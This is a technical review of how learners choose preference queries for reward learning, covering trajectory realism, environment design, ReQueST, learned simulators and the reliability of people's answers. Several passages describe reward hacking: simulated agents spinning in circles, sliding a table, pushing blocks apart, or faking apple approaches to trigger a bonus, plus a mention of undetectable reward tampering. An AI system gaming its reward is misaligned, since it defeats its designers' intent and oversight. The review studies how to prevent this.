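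Katz and colleagues had already used the same score in their 2019 aircraft study, where they tested several values of μ in simulation. Low values worked poorly, and performance stopped improving at about 500. At that value, the distance term dominates at first. The three unknown weights were positive and added up to 1, so the distance term could reach about 700, while the product of the probability densities started at about 4. The learner therefore began by picking roughly the two most distant samples it had.

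Optimising the trajectories removes a lot of senseless behaviour. If every weight is positive, a trajectory can't be optimal when another is better on at least one feature and no worse on the others. In the earlier example with two features, suppose the car's only options are to crash (losing 20 points on collision avoidance), leave the road (losing 20 on lane keeping), pass too close (losing 2 on collision avoidance) or drift over the line (losing 2 on lane keeping). A person with weights of (0.75, 0.25) on collision avoidance and lane keeping would want the car to drift over the line, and a person with weights of (0.25, 0.75) would want it to pass too close, so the query compares two ordinary faults.

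The more realistic question is less informative. Under the logistic model, the choice between crashing and leaving the road would provide 0.999 bits of information, while the choice between the two ordinary faults would provide only 0.16. The learner would need at least seven answers to the mild question to learn as much as from one answer to the extreme one, assuming the model is right about how reliably people answer both.

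The 2021 user study doesn't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile. Katz and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a fifth feature that the designers had missed. Each of the 15 drivers answered 100 queries, then 75 test queries that were the same for everyone. The researchers trained the network on each driver's first 70 answers and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. The extra feature improved predictions on the test queries for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. It also made the best trajectories vary more between drivers. With only the four hand-coded features, these had been almost identical for all but one driver.

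These results support learning extra features. But the learner chose everyone's queries in the same way, and the researchers also built the test queries from optimised trajectories. No group answered unrealistic queries, so the study can't show that realistic ones produce better answers or better reward functions.

The queries also covered only part of what a driver might care about, because the learner optimised every trajectory for the four hand-coded features. If someone dislikes jerky steering, for example, the two options will differ in jerkiness only by chance, so the network will learn little about that preference.

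### Why an optimal trajectory can still look absurd

An optimal trajectory may not be sensible if its reward function isn't. In the example with four options, suppose the learner samples weights of (1, 0), so that only collision avoidance counts. Drifting over the line and leaving the road both have a reward of 0, so the optimiser could return either, even though drifting is milder. With weights of (0.99, 0.01), drifting has the higher reward again, but only by 0.18 points, so an imprecise search could miss it.

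The learner is most likely to sample such lopsided weights early on, when it knows little about the person. The distance term makes these weights more likely to appear in a query, because the vectors farthest apart tend to put nearly all their weight on different features.

In the driving simulator, reversing away from the red car can be a very good plan if avoiding that car is all that matters. This may be why backward driving appeared in the 2021 study's queries. The participant who kept choosing it could do so only because the learner had shown it.

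A reward function can also leave something out. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases from other researchers' work. A simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin rapidly in circles, and a simulated robot tasked with sliding a block across a table learned to slide the whole table.

Designers can prevent some unrealistic queries by fixing the weights they already know. In the aircraft study, Katz and colleagues set the reward for landing at 10,000, so that every query would show aircraft that landed, and also fixed the penalty for flying backwards. The answers determined only the weights on acceleration, jerk and speed near the ground. This works only for faults that designers anticipate or, as with the backward flight, have already seen.

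As the answers accumulate, the sampled weights should move closer to the person's own, and the trajectories should look more sensible. But wrong answers can push the belief, and therefore the queries, in the wrong direction. In the aircraft simulations, the learner got close to the true weights after about 40 queries when 20 per cent of the answers were wrong, but not when 30 per cent were.

### Asking people to choose between reward functions

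In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) made a similar case for optimal behaviour. Their learner asks people to choose between reward functions instead of trajectories, but people can judge each reward function by the behaviour it produces. The researchers argue that this behaviour is easier to understand than a random trajectory because it is optimal for some reward.

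In their example, Alice is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She dislikes layovers and overnight flights, but her reward function penalises only price and layovers. The assistant picks a nonstop daytime flight for 7 dollars, which is what she wanted, so she doesn't notice the mistake. The learner then offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy an overnight flight for 6 dollars and the other a daytime flight for 8 dollars. She wouldn't have picked either ticket, but her choice of the daytime flight shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. Somebody might still buy either ticket, so a query can be realistic without including anything the person wants.

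Another version of the method fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set the remaining few. She could move a slider for each one and watch how the behaviour changes.

When Alice chooses between complete reward functions, the learner picks the options from a pool of 100 by information gain. It calculates the behaviour for each one in advance, so it doesn't have to plan while she waits. However, its queries can't include behaviour that no reward function in the pool produces. In simulated flight shopping and navigation tasks with 20 features, these queries did substantially better than random ones.

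Simulated people gave all the answers, so the experiments didn't test whether optimal behaviour is easier to understand. Mindermann and colleagues expected some comparisons to be hard, because two reward functions can differ on many features at once. They also noted that the learner can't find the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If none of the available flights leave overnight, no choice between them can show what Alice thinks of overnight flights. The researchers suggested that the learner could design new environments to get around this.

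### Changing the situation as well as the behaviour

CRED, a method from Tung and colleagues, designs new environments. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short paved route or a long paved one. A customer who minds the robot crossing grass and a customer who doesn't would both choose the short route, so their choices wouldn't show how they feel about grass. If the short route crosses grass instead, they may choose differently.

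CRED combines two searches, one for the environment and one for the pair of trajectories:

1. The learner proposes an environment, such as a surface for each street on a map.
2. It samples weight vectors, keeps a smaller set that point in very different directions, and plans the best trajectory for each in that environment.
3. It keeps the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.
4. It uses the result to propose another environment and repeats the process. After a fixed number of attempts, it asks the best query it has found.

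Written as one formula, the learner looks for

max over θ of [ max over ξ_A, ξ_B of F(ξ_A, ξ_B; θ) ]

where θ describes the environment and F is the information gain. To avoid trying every environment, the learner fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and next tries the environment where the estimated score plus a multiple of its margin of error is highest. Because the final choice depends on information gain, two distant weight vectors that lead to the same trajectory score zero.

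The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 20 environments and ten weight vectors, for instance, the learner would have to plan 200 trajectories for a single query. For some tasks, each plan requires training a new policy by reinforcement learning.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tested an earlier version with ten simulated users. The robot learned in one setting and then had to navigate others. The table shows the average reward it lost in the new settings compared with the best possible behaviour.

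| How the learner built its queries | Grid with four terrains | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| Optimal trajectories, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Random trajectories, fixed environment | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Best-guess policy with some random actions, fixed environment | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Best-guess policy with some random actions, designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |

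When the environment was fixed, optimal trajectories did no better than random ones on the grid and worse on the street map. Tung and colleagues point out that the random trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so they could cover a wider range of feature values. This suggests that requiring sensible behaviour in a single setting limits what the learner can find out. Designing the environment seems to make up for this limit, and the robot in each query still heads for its destination. But the results varied a lot between runs, and CRED's lead was statistically significant only on the grid.

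The 2026 version added simulated tests in which a spacecraft landed in varying winds and a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table. With CRED, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for a navigation task, higher than with either of the two main alternatives. In navigation, though, random trajectories in randomly chosen environments were competitive with CRED.

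They then compared the methods in a study of 25 people, who answered six queries per task for each method. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that they could compare the learned rewards with a known answer. The table gives medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories, random environments | Best-guess policy |
|---|---|---|---|
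| Correlation with true reward, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its lead over random trajectories in reward accuracy on the table task. The navigation result is the most interesting for realism because participants found routes that wandered without reaching the goal harder to interpret, while a simulated user can easily score them.

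This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing sensible queries against senseless ones on real people. However, CRED also chose its environments more carefully, which confounds the comparison. The participants rated how hard the choices were, not how plausible the behaviour looked. They also applied preferences they had been given, which may be easier than working out their own.

CRED still depends on the designer's features and the learner's current belief, and it adds the risk of unrealistic environments. In the 2026 navigation task, the learner could change only the surfaces along the shortest path, which kept the map recognisable. With more freedom, it could generate queries set in an unrealistic town.

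### Keeping a demonstration among the options

A person's own demonstration can also anchor a query. DemPref uses demonstrations mainly to form the learner's initial belief, but Palan and colleagues also proposed an optional step called Iterated Correction, which keeps the demonstration as one of the options:

1. The learner generates two new trajectories and shows them alongside the demonstration.
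2. The person ranks all three.
3. The trajectory in first place takes the demonstration's place in the next query.

This is meant to ensure that at least one option is always reasonably close to what the person wants. The learner treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct ranking is

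[e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)] = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49

There are six possible rankings, so one query can provide up to 2.6 bits.

In simulated driving with a poor demonstration, the learner learned as much from ten queries with Iterated Correction as from many more than 25 without it. With a good demonstration, ten queries with it matched about 20 without it. The gains in a spacecraft-landing task were smaller, and with a good demonstration they weren't statistically significant. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal favors varied trajectories, so it rarely generates improvements on a demonstration that is already good. Part of the benefit may have come from ranking three options, since rankings sped up learning in a separate experiment without demonstrations.

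It is unknown whether the anchor helps real people. The DemPref user study left out Iterated Correction, though one participant said the queries were tricky to understand.

The anchor also makes only one of the options realistic. Volume removal still chooses the other two, and both could be absurd. The person would then rank the demonstration first, as the learner could probably have predicted, and would still have to decide which absurd trajectory was better. The method also needs someone who can give a usable demonstration, and many participants in the study struggled to control the robot arm.

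### Choosing from behaviour that has already happened

If every trajectory in a pool comes from a machine in operation, a learner that selects from the pool can show only what the machine has done. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, from May 2026, tests this kind of selection and a form of synthesis that stays close to it. The machine is a simulated system of three masses joined by springs, and a controller pushes the outer two to bring everything to rest.

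For the pool, the researchers ran ten controllers with random settings and recorded pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair started from the same state, because otherwise a person might prefer one simply for having an easier start. The learner began with 20 labelled pairs and chose 20 more from a pool of 280, using the score

score = uncertainty × (distance from labelled pairs + distance between the two trajectories)

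Uncertainty is highest when the learner gives each trajectory a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, as it always does when the two are identical. The last distance lowers the score of such pairs, but not to zero, because they can still be far from the pairs that already have labels.

The synthesis method picks a starting state far from the earlier ones. From there, it runs one trajectory with the controller it has learned so far and another with a controller chosen at random from a collection that includes the original ten and earlier learned versions. Every trajectory therefore comes from a controller designed to bring the masses to rest within the force limits. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no way to explore and can get stuck on one solution.

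| Training data | Average time to settle (steps) | Longest time to settle (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 labels, pool-based selection | 8.48 | 13 |
| 40 labels, synthesis | 9.55 | 19 |
| 300 labels, the entire pool | 8.86 | 17 |

Across 200 starting states, the pool-based controller won 101 times against the controller trained on 300 labels, and the synthesis controller won 98 times. Both methods therefore roughly matched a controller trained on more than seven times as many labels.

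A fixed rule stood in for people, preferring whichever trajectory settled sooner and breaking ties by the smaller maximum force. The 40 labels also don't count the comparisons made after each new answer, when the researchers trained two versions of the controller and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time. They point out that in practice a person would have to make those comparisons too. The study shows that a learner can use fewer labels while choosing among plausible trajectories, but it didn't test whether plausibility made the answers better.

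Ten random controllers give a more realistic pool than random actions do, but recordings of the machine in ordinary use would be better still. Such recordings would leave gaps, however. Normal driving includes few emergencies, so recordings of it would provide few comparisons for learning how someone weighs a collision against leaving the road, a choice a car may one day have to make.

Realism may also matter less than these methods assume. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) found that comparisons of imagined, possibly implausible trajectories worked at least as well as comparisons of real ones when a known reward function supplied the answers. It left open whether people could make sense of such comparisons.

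## When is an unrealistic query worth asking?

Realistic queries can fail to show a learner what a person would want in an emergency. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can continue along the current track or divert the train onto another, and there may be people on either. Suppose the learner is considering two reward functions. The consequentialist one depends only on how many people the train hits. The deontological one forbids steering the train at anyone who would otherwise have been safe.

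| People on current track | People on other track | Consequentialist choice | Deontological choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 1 | 3 | Continue | Continue |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Continue |

The two reward functions agree in the first two situations, so no number of answers about those situations could show a learner which function is correct. A single error-free answer about the third would.

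If the reward is a weighted sum of the right features, a learner may not need to ask about extreme cases such as crashes, because the same weights apply there as in ordinary traffic. A neural network has no such fixed structure, so it can fit every answer about ordinary traffic and still be badly wrong about a crash.

Rare situations are also often dangerous. A machine that learns by trial and error may have to drive off a cliff to learn that doing so is bad. A learner that can construct a hypothetical fall and ask a person about it avoids the damage.

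### How ReQueST builds a query

Reddy and colleagues designed a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) to ask such questions. It works like this:

1. A machine explores its training environment, usually with random actions. The learner fits a generative model to the recordings, which estimates how likely each starting state is and which state will follow each action.
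2. The learner uses this model to construct hypothetical trajectories.
3. A person labels every step of each trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The learner trains four neural networks on the labels and goes back to step 2.
5. Once the person is satisfied with the learned reward, the machine uses it to plan its actions.

People therefore label individual steps instead of comparing pairs, although the researchers say that comparisons would also work in principle. Each label has a fixed reward. In a car-racing game, for example, reaching a new piece of road (good) is worth 10 points, leaving the road (unsafe) is worth −1, and anything else is worth 0. If the networks predict that a step has a 50 per cent chance of being good and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8.

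Ideally, the learner would choose the query that most improves the machine's performance after deployment, but the situations the machine will face are unknown. Instead, in each round the learner builds one trajectory for each of four scores.

| Score | Trajectory it favours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | One whose labels the networks disagree about most | To get answers that will probably change the predictions |
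| High predicted reward | One that looks excellent according to the learned reward | To find mistakes that a machine would exploit |
| Low predicted reward | One that looks unsafe according to the learned reward | To collect examples of danger, which ordinary data often lack |
| Novelty | One that differs from those already labelled | To cover unfamiliar behaviour, especially early on, when the uncertainty estimates are poor |

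The high-reward score is a defence against reward hacking, in which a machine scores well through behaviour nobody wanted. In one simulated task, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The initial demonstrations started in the lower left corner and moved up and to the right, across neutral ground, to the goal. The networks wrongly extrapolated that continuing past the goal in the same direction would also be good. The first high-reward queries therefore showed the agent in the upper right corner, and a simulated person labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward trajectories began to end inside the goal, so the learner had corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

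To control how realistic the queries are, the learner maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the trajectory, J is one of the four scores, p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the generative model, and λ sets the weight on realism. Suppose one trajectory has a score of 0.9 and a log-likelihood of −20, while another has a score of 0.5 and a log-likelihood of −5. If λ is 0, the learner picks the first. If λ is 0.1, the totals are −1.1 and 0, so it picks the second.

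The likelihood measures only one kind of realism. It is proportional to

p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where the s terms are states and the a terms are actions. The formula asks whether the starting state is familiar and whether each state plausibly follows from the last state and action. It does not ask whether anyone would choose those actions. A car that steers straight off the road can be as likely as one that follows it. A high λ therefore pushes queries towards being feasible without making the behaviour sensible, which is why the learner can still ask about hazards.

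### How much weight to put on realism

Reddy and colleagues varied λ in three tasks. At one extreme, λ = 0, the learner can choose every state freely, even if no action could lead from one to the next. At the other extreme, which they write as λ = ∞, the learner chooses the actions and the learned dynamics model calculates the states that follow.

| Task | How the test differed from training | Best setting |
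|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Trained on 5 to 9, tested on 0 to 4 | An intermediate λ |
| Crossing the square | Started in the opposite corner, near the trap | λ = 0 |
| Car racing | No deliberate difference | λ = ∞ |

The researchers designed the navigation task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should win, and tested only the two extremes of λ. Each query showed a single step from the lower left corner, and the agent could move at most a hundredth of the square's width per step, so with λ = ∞ the learner couldn't generate queries about a trap on the far side. Setting λ = 0 let it place the agent anywhere. The result confirms that the method can work as intended, but doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

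The digit result is less predictable, but the setup made it easier to achieve. The researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits, so the learner could construct recognisable pictures of digits that were missing from the training environment. This would probably have been much harder if the generator had never been trained on those digits.

In car racing, even high finite values of λ produced incomprehensible queries. The researchers had to start each trajectory from a real recorded state and change how the optimiser represented the rest. They suggest that strict feasibility works best here because training and testing are similar and because people may find stranger queries hard to interpret. Simulated people supplied all the labels, so the experiment supports only the first reason. Each result came from only three random seeds.

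Unusual queries helped when the agent later faced situations that its training hadn't covered. Reddy and colleagues also evaluated the digit and navigation rewards in the training environment, where ReQueST did no better than asking about real trajectories and sometimes did worse. In the new navigation setting, agents trained on real trajectories failed 75 per cent of the time, while ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. When real people answer the queries, they must also be able to tell what a query shows and judge it.

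Unrealistic queries can also help when the starting position stays the same. In car racing, where the starting conditions didn't change, ReQueST beat the methods that used real trajectories, mostly because their queries rarely showed a car leaving the road. Removing the low-reward queries hurt ReQueST's performance more than removing any other kind. Recorded behaviour may therefore leave out important hazards even when the machine will work in the same place.

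### A test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena. In one version of the task, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and were told to avoid falling. The researchers used recordings of this to train a model that generated video of what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. People then spent ten hours giving feedback on 700 imaginary clips. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment, with the lowest possible value whenever it got too close to the edge. The first 500 clips used random actions. For the other 200, the learner optimised the actions to give the highest or lowest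 predicted reward.

ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. When the researchers removed the recordings of falls and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe, so it could apparently learn to avoid falling from clips that showed only the approach to the edge. But the ordinary agent ate all three apples, while ReQueST's ate two on average.

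In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task. Its agent planned with a reward learned from people's feedback, so moving the blocks couldn't raise its score. But ReQueST didn't prevent all reward hacking. The researchers had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the agent received whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away instead of eating it. The learner had optimised its queries for the learned reward without this bonus, so it wasn't searching for this behaviour.

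People also needed coherent video to give useful feedback. Apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and long clips could become a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a value of zero if they couldn't see what was happening, which was also the value for a view with no apples. A hazard that was too unclear to recognise could therefore be labelled as harmless in the training data. An option to skip the clip would have avoided this.

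The study shows that people can teach a machine about hazards through model-generated video, at least in a fairly simple world. It doesn't show how much the optimised clips contributed, because the researchers didn't compare them with an equal number of random ones. It also didn't test λ, because each clip began with a real view and the model generated the rest.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method assumes people can recognise unsafe states or the situations leading up to them. Some accidents, such as a robot dropping a porcelain cup, give little warning, although a model might learn about these from safer examples with plastic cups. A more serious problem would be a machine that tampers with its reward in a way people can't recognise, because showing them a clip of it wouldn't help.

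### Making queries with learned simulators

Later researchers have looked for ways to use learned simulators, often called world models, with less human effort. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced ReQueST's step-by-step labels with comparisons, which they expected to be less work for people. Their planner tries many action sequences in the simulator, keeps the most promising ones, and in the next round tries sequences similar to those. The learner saves trajectories from every round and uses information gain to choose pairs from them. The early rounds provide variety, and the last round provides trajectories that score highly under the current learned reward, so people can correct that reward where it is wrong.

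Another option is to let a person find the hazards. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person drove a car inside a learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The learner then picked random pairs of short clips from this driving for comparison.

A test compared this way of making clips with ReQueST, using the same type of step-by-step label for both. ReQueST took over three minutes to construct each clip, and its best model needed 75 clips, so the person had to wait about four hours in total. The human driver's clips were more varied, and the resulting agent scored higher, although the difference was borderline (p = 0.06). The two agents did not differ significantly in how often they drove on the grass.

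Changing the questions improved safety more. The researchers asked people whether each clip was safe and, only if both were, which one they preferred. The learner gave more weight to answers about safety than to ordinary preferences. The resulting agent spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on plain comparisons, but it also drove more cautiously and tended to cover less new road.

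Two people saw the same 600 questions and could skip any of them. Both skipped 172, for reasons including ambiguous situations and hallucinated images. Among the questions they both answered, they disagreed on about 2 per cent of those that showed something unsafe and 23 per cent of those that didn't. Hazards can evidently be easier to judge than ordinary driving when the images are clear and the rule is as simple as staying on the road, but two people are too few to show how widely this holds.

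A clear image can still mislead people if the simulator gets the physics wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary agent that reaches the end of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes the legitimate seven-step route. A person who is asked which agent did better may choose the faster one. The learner would then reward a plan that works only because of the simulator's mistake.

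The researchers propose asking which trajectory is more physically realistic and using the answers to repair the simulator. An implausible trajectory is useful here because it exposes an error in the simulator. In 10-by-10 mazes, the simulator initially predicted 87.6 per cent of moves correctly. After 1,600 answers, that share rose to 97.2 per cent when the learner asked about uncertain areas and 93.2 per cent when it asked about random ones. A program that knew the true dynamics gave all the answers. The researchers expect people to spot obvious errors easily, and they cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations in which people reliably identified physical violations in generated video.

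Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep queries away from situations that the simulator predicts poorly. Their learner looks for trajectories with uncertain rewards but penalizes uncertain dynamics. In a simulation of treating patients with sepsis, it needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best possible score on a 100-point scale. A learner that chose the most uncertain pairs from recorded trajectories needed about 642. Part of this advantage came from focusing on policies that might be optimal, but in a small artificial task, performance fell when the researchers removed the penalty from query generation.

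The final policy in this method also avoids unfamiliar situations, so questions about them would mostly be wasted. That makes sense for a doctor's assistant that can stick to well-documented treatments. A self-driving car can't always avoid unfamiliar situations, such as a child running into the road.

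## How does the choice of query affect the reliability of the answers?

An answer is reliable if it matches what the person actually prefers and they would give it again if asked. In the logistic model, reliability depends only on the gap in reward between the two options. Experiments with people support this when the options differ in one obvious way, but there is much less evidence about options that differ in many ways or that are both far from anything the person wants.

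### Options that are too similar

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, tested how well people judge clips that are almost equally good. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and picked the one that did the task better. The researchers collected 60 answers at each of several differences in return, the total true reward a clip earns. As the difference shrank, the labellers agreed with the true reward less often.

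In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test but let labellers skip pairs they couldn't judge. When the difference in return was larger, labellers skipped fewer pairs and judged the rest more accurately.

In both studies, the researchers did the labelling themselves, following instructions that told them what counted as better. For a walking robot in the second study, they had to pick the more stable clip, breaking ties by speed or smoothness and then by posture. These experiments therefore measured whether people who know the criterion can see which clip meets it. Ordinary users also have to work out what they want, so they would probably be less reliable.

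Selecting "informative" pairs can make the problem worse. Mu and colleagues analysed what happens when a learner picks the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most. They assumed that each network's estimate of a clip's return is the true return plus an independent random error. The variance of the networks' predictions is then approximately

variance ≈ m(1 − m)(1 − 1/t)

where m is the average predicted probability that the better clip wins, and t is a constant that depends on the size of the errors. Because m(1 − m) is largest when m = ½, disagreement is highest when the clips are equally good. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the variance is about 0.063 for equal returns, 0.038 for a difference of 2 and 0.011 for a difference of 4.

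The result assumes that a network's errors on the two clips are independent, so it applies to clips that look different but are about equally good. If the clips are nearly identical, a network will make nearly the same error on both, so the errors cancel and the disagreement disappears.

The CLARIFY experiments show how large the effect can be. A program stood in for the person and skipped any pair of clips whose returns differed by less than half the average return for clips of that length. The table shows the share of selected pairs that the program could judge. The baseline is a plain reward network that didn't use disagreement to select pairs.

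| Task | Disagreement | Baseline | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Hammering a nail | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| Sweeping an object into a target area | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Two-legged walking | 16% | 36% | 47% |

Disagreement produced the fewest clear pairs on every task. Yet in the paper's main comparison, the learner that used disagreement outperformed the baseline on all nine tasks, so its hard questions may still have been worth asking. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper reports a much higher baseline score in another test under what appear to be the same conditions.

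### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

S-EPOA is a method for finding clearer pairs. The robot first practises without any reward until it has learned a range of distinct behaviours, or skills. The learner then compares clips of different skills and picks the pair with the highest value of

score = (1 + difference in estimated return) × (1 + disagreement)

where both quantities range from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference in return scores 2, while a pair with 0.6 on both scores 2.56. The rule therefore favours pairs that do fairly well on both.

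In simulation, S-EPOA raised the share of distinguishable pairs from 24 to 46 per cent for a two-legged runner, but only from 25 to 29 per cent for a four-legged one. Human labellers also found its pairs easier to tell apart than those from three other methods. However, S-EPOA also learned faster on the four-legged task when the simulated teacher never made mistakes, so the variety of skills probably helped in ways other than making the answers more reliable.

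CLARIFY works with recorded behaviour, so the robot doesn't need to practise:

1. The learner asks about some random pairs and lets the person skip any that are unclear.
2. It trains a network to place every clip on a map. Training moves two clips apart if the person could choose between them and together if the person skipped the pair. It also groups preferred clips with other preferred clips, and rejected clips with other rejected ones.
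3. The learner estimates which distances on the map usually lead to clear answers, and randomly discards candidate pairs so that more of the remaining ones have those distances.
4. From what is left, it asks about the pairs with the most disagreement.

The researchers compared CLARIFY with disagreement alone by labelling clips of a walking robot themselves. They gave 100 answers in each of three runs per method.

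| Measure | CLARIFY | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the labellers could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Agreement with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the final behaviour | 421 | 266 |

This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of query affects how accurately people answer. It comes from only one task, though, and the labellers had a stake in the result.

Choosing only clear pairs can make the answers less useful. When Mu and colleagues selected only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 78 to 61 per cent for turning a dial and from 68 to 49 per cent for sweeping. They suspect that the selected pairs were not varied enough.

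*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects for visible differences in movement. Its learner samples random pairs of clips, keeps the 30 per cent with the most motion, and then picks the pairs whose clips differ most in the direction the robot's gripper moves. It finds each clip's main direction with principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which the gripper's positions vary most. The sign of the result is arbitrary, so two clips in which the gripper moves the same way along the same line could be scored as opposites unless the program corrects for this.

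On six simulated tasks, SENIOR reached an average success rate of 97 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the method it was built on. Part of the gain came from a bonus for exploring places similar to those in earlier queries, but the selection rule also helped without the bonus. Easier pairs could not have reduced mistakes, because a program gave all the answers and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They must have helped for another reason, perhaps because clips with more movement contain more information about the task. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers made 10 per cent of the answers wrong, so reliable answers would matter in practice. However, the study didn't test whether people answer SENIOR's questions more accurately.

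### Letting people say "about equal"

A person who can't choose between two options may guess if the learner forces them to pick one. Bıyık and colleagues therefore allow a third answer, "about equal", with these probabilities:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + (R(A) − R(B))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The number δ is roughly the smallest difference in reward that people notice. If δ = 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formulas reduce to the standard logistic model. If δ = 1 and the two options have the same reward, the person answers "about equal" 46 per cent of the time and picks each option 27 per cent of the time.

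In the earlier two-driver example, where the car either keeps its speed (A) or slows down (B), R(A) − R(B) is 1.6 for the hurried person. With δ = 1, that person picks A with probability 0.646, B with probability 0.069 and "about equal" with probability 0.285. Adding the third answer raises the expected information gain from 0.39 to 0.44 bits. It also makes choices of A or B more reliable, because people who see little difference no longer have to guess.

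Methods differ in how they use a refusal to choose. The formulas above treat "about equal" as evidence that the two rewards are close. CLARIFY instead leaves skipped pairs out of reward learning and uses them only to learn which clips are hard to compare.

The difference between "about equal" and "I can't judge" is important for strange queries. Someone choosing between a car that crashes and a car that reverses off the road may have no idea which is worse, even if one is much worse by their own standards. If they can only answer "about equal", the learner will wrongly infer that the two rewards are close. A separate "I can't judge" answer would avoid this mistake.

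### Options that are too different

SENIOR selects pairs with strong contrasts, but too much contrast may make a question harder to answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (May 2026) argues that people may have no common basis for comparing two options that are too far apart. It introduces a confidence-aware response model in which pairs can be too close together or too far apart for reliable answers.

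The model assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Let D_A and D_B be the squared distances from that point to options A and B. One standard logistic version of this idea is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(D_B − D_A)))

where k is a constant that represents the person's reliability. The new model assumes that people misjudge each squared distance by an amount that grows in proportion to it:

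P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = (D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²))

Here σ₀ sets the overall size of the errors.

Suppose someone wants a delivery robot to wait 3 metres to the right of their door. The table shows how likely they are to pick the closer of two waiting places if k = 0.1 and σ₀ = 0.3. Negative numbers are places to the left of the door.

| Waiting places (metres) | Logistic model | Confidence-aware model |
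|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 52% | 61% |
| 3 and 7 | 83% | 97% |
| 0 and 10 | 98% | 94% |
| −15 and 25 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

In this example, moving the options apart always makes the answer more reliable in the logistic model, but in the new model reliability rises and then falls. In the last row, both places are a long walk away, and the person has trouble judging which is worse.

The formula depends on how bad both options are, not simply on how far apart they are. If one waiting place is exactly right, f reaches its maximum of 1/σ₀, however far away the other is. But the learner doesn't know the person's ideal, so it places the two options on opposite sides of its best guess, and moving them farther apart usually makes both worse.

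In an approximate calculation in the paper, each option's distance from the best guess is the square root of the learner's total variance. This distance is 3 when the variance is 9 and falls to 1 once the answers have reduced the variance to 1, so the questions test smaller differences as the learner becomes more certain. The full method finds the distance numerically because the distance also depends on σ₀.

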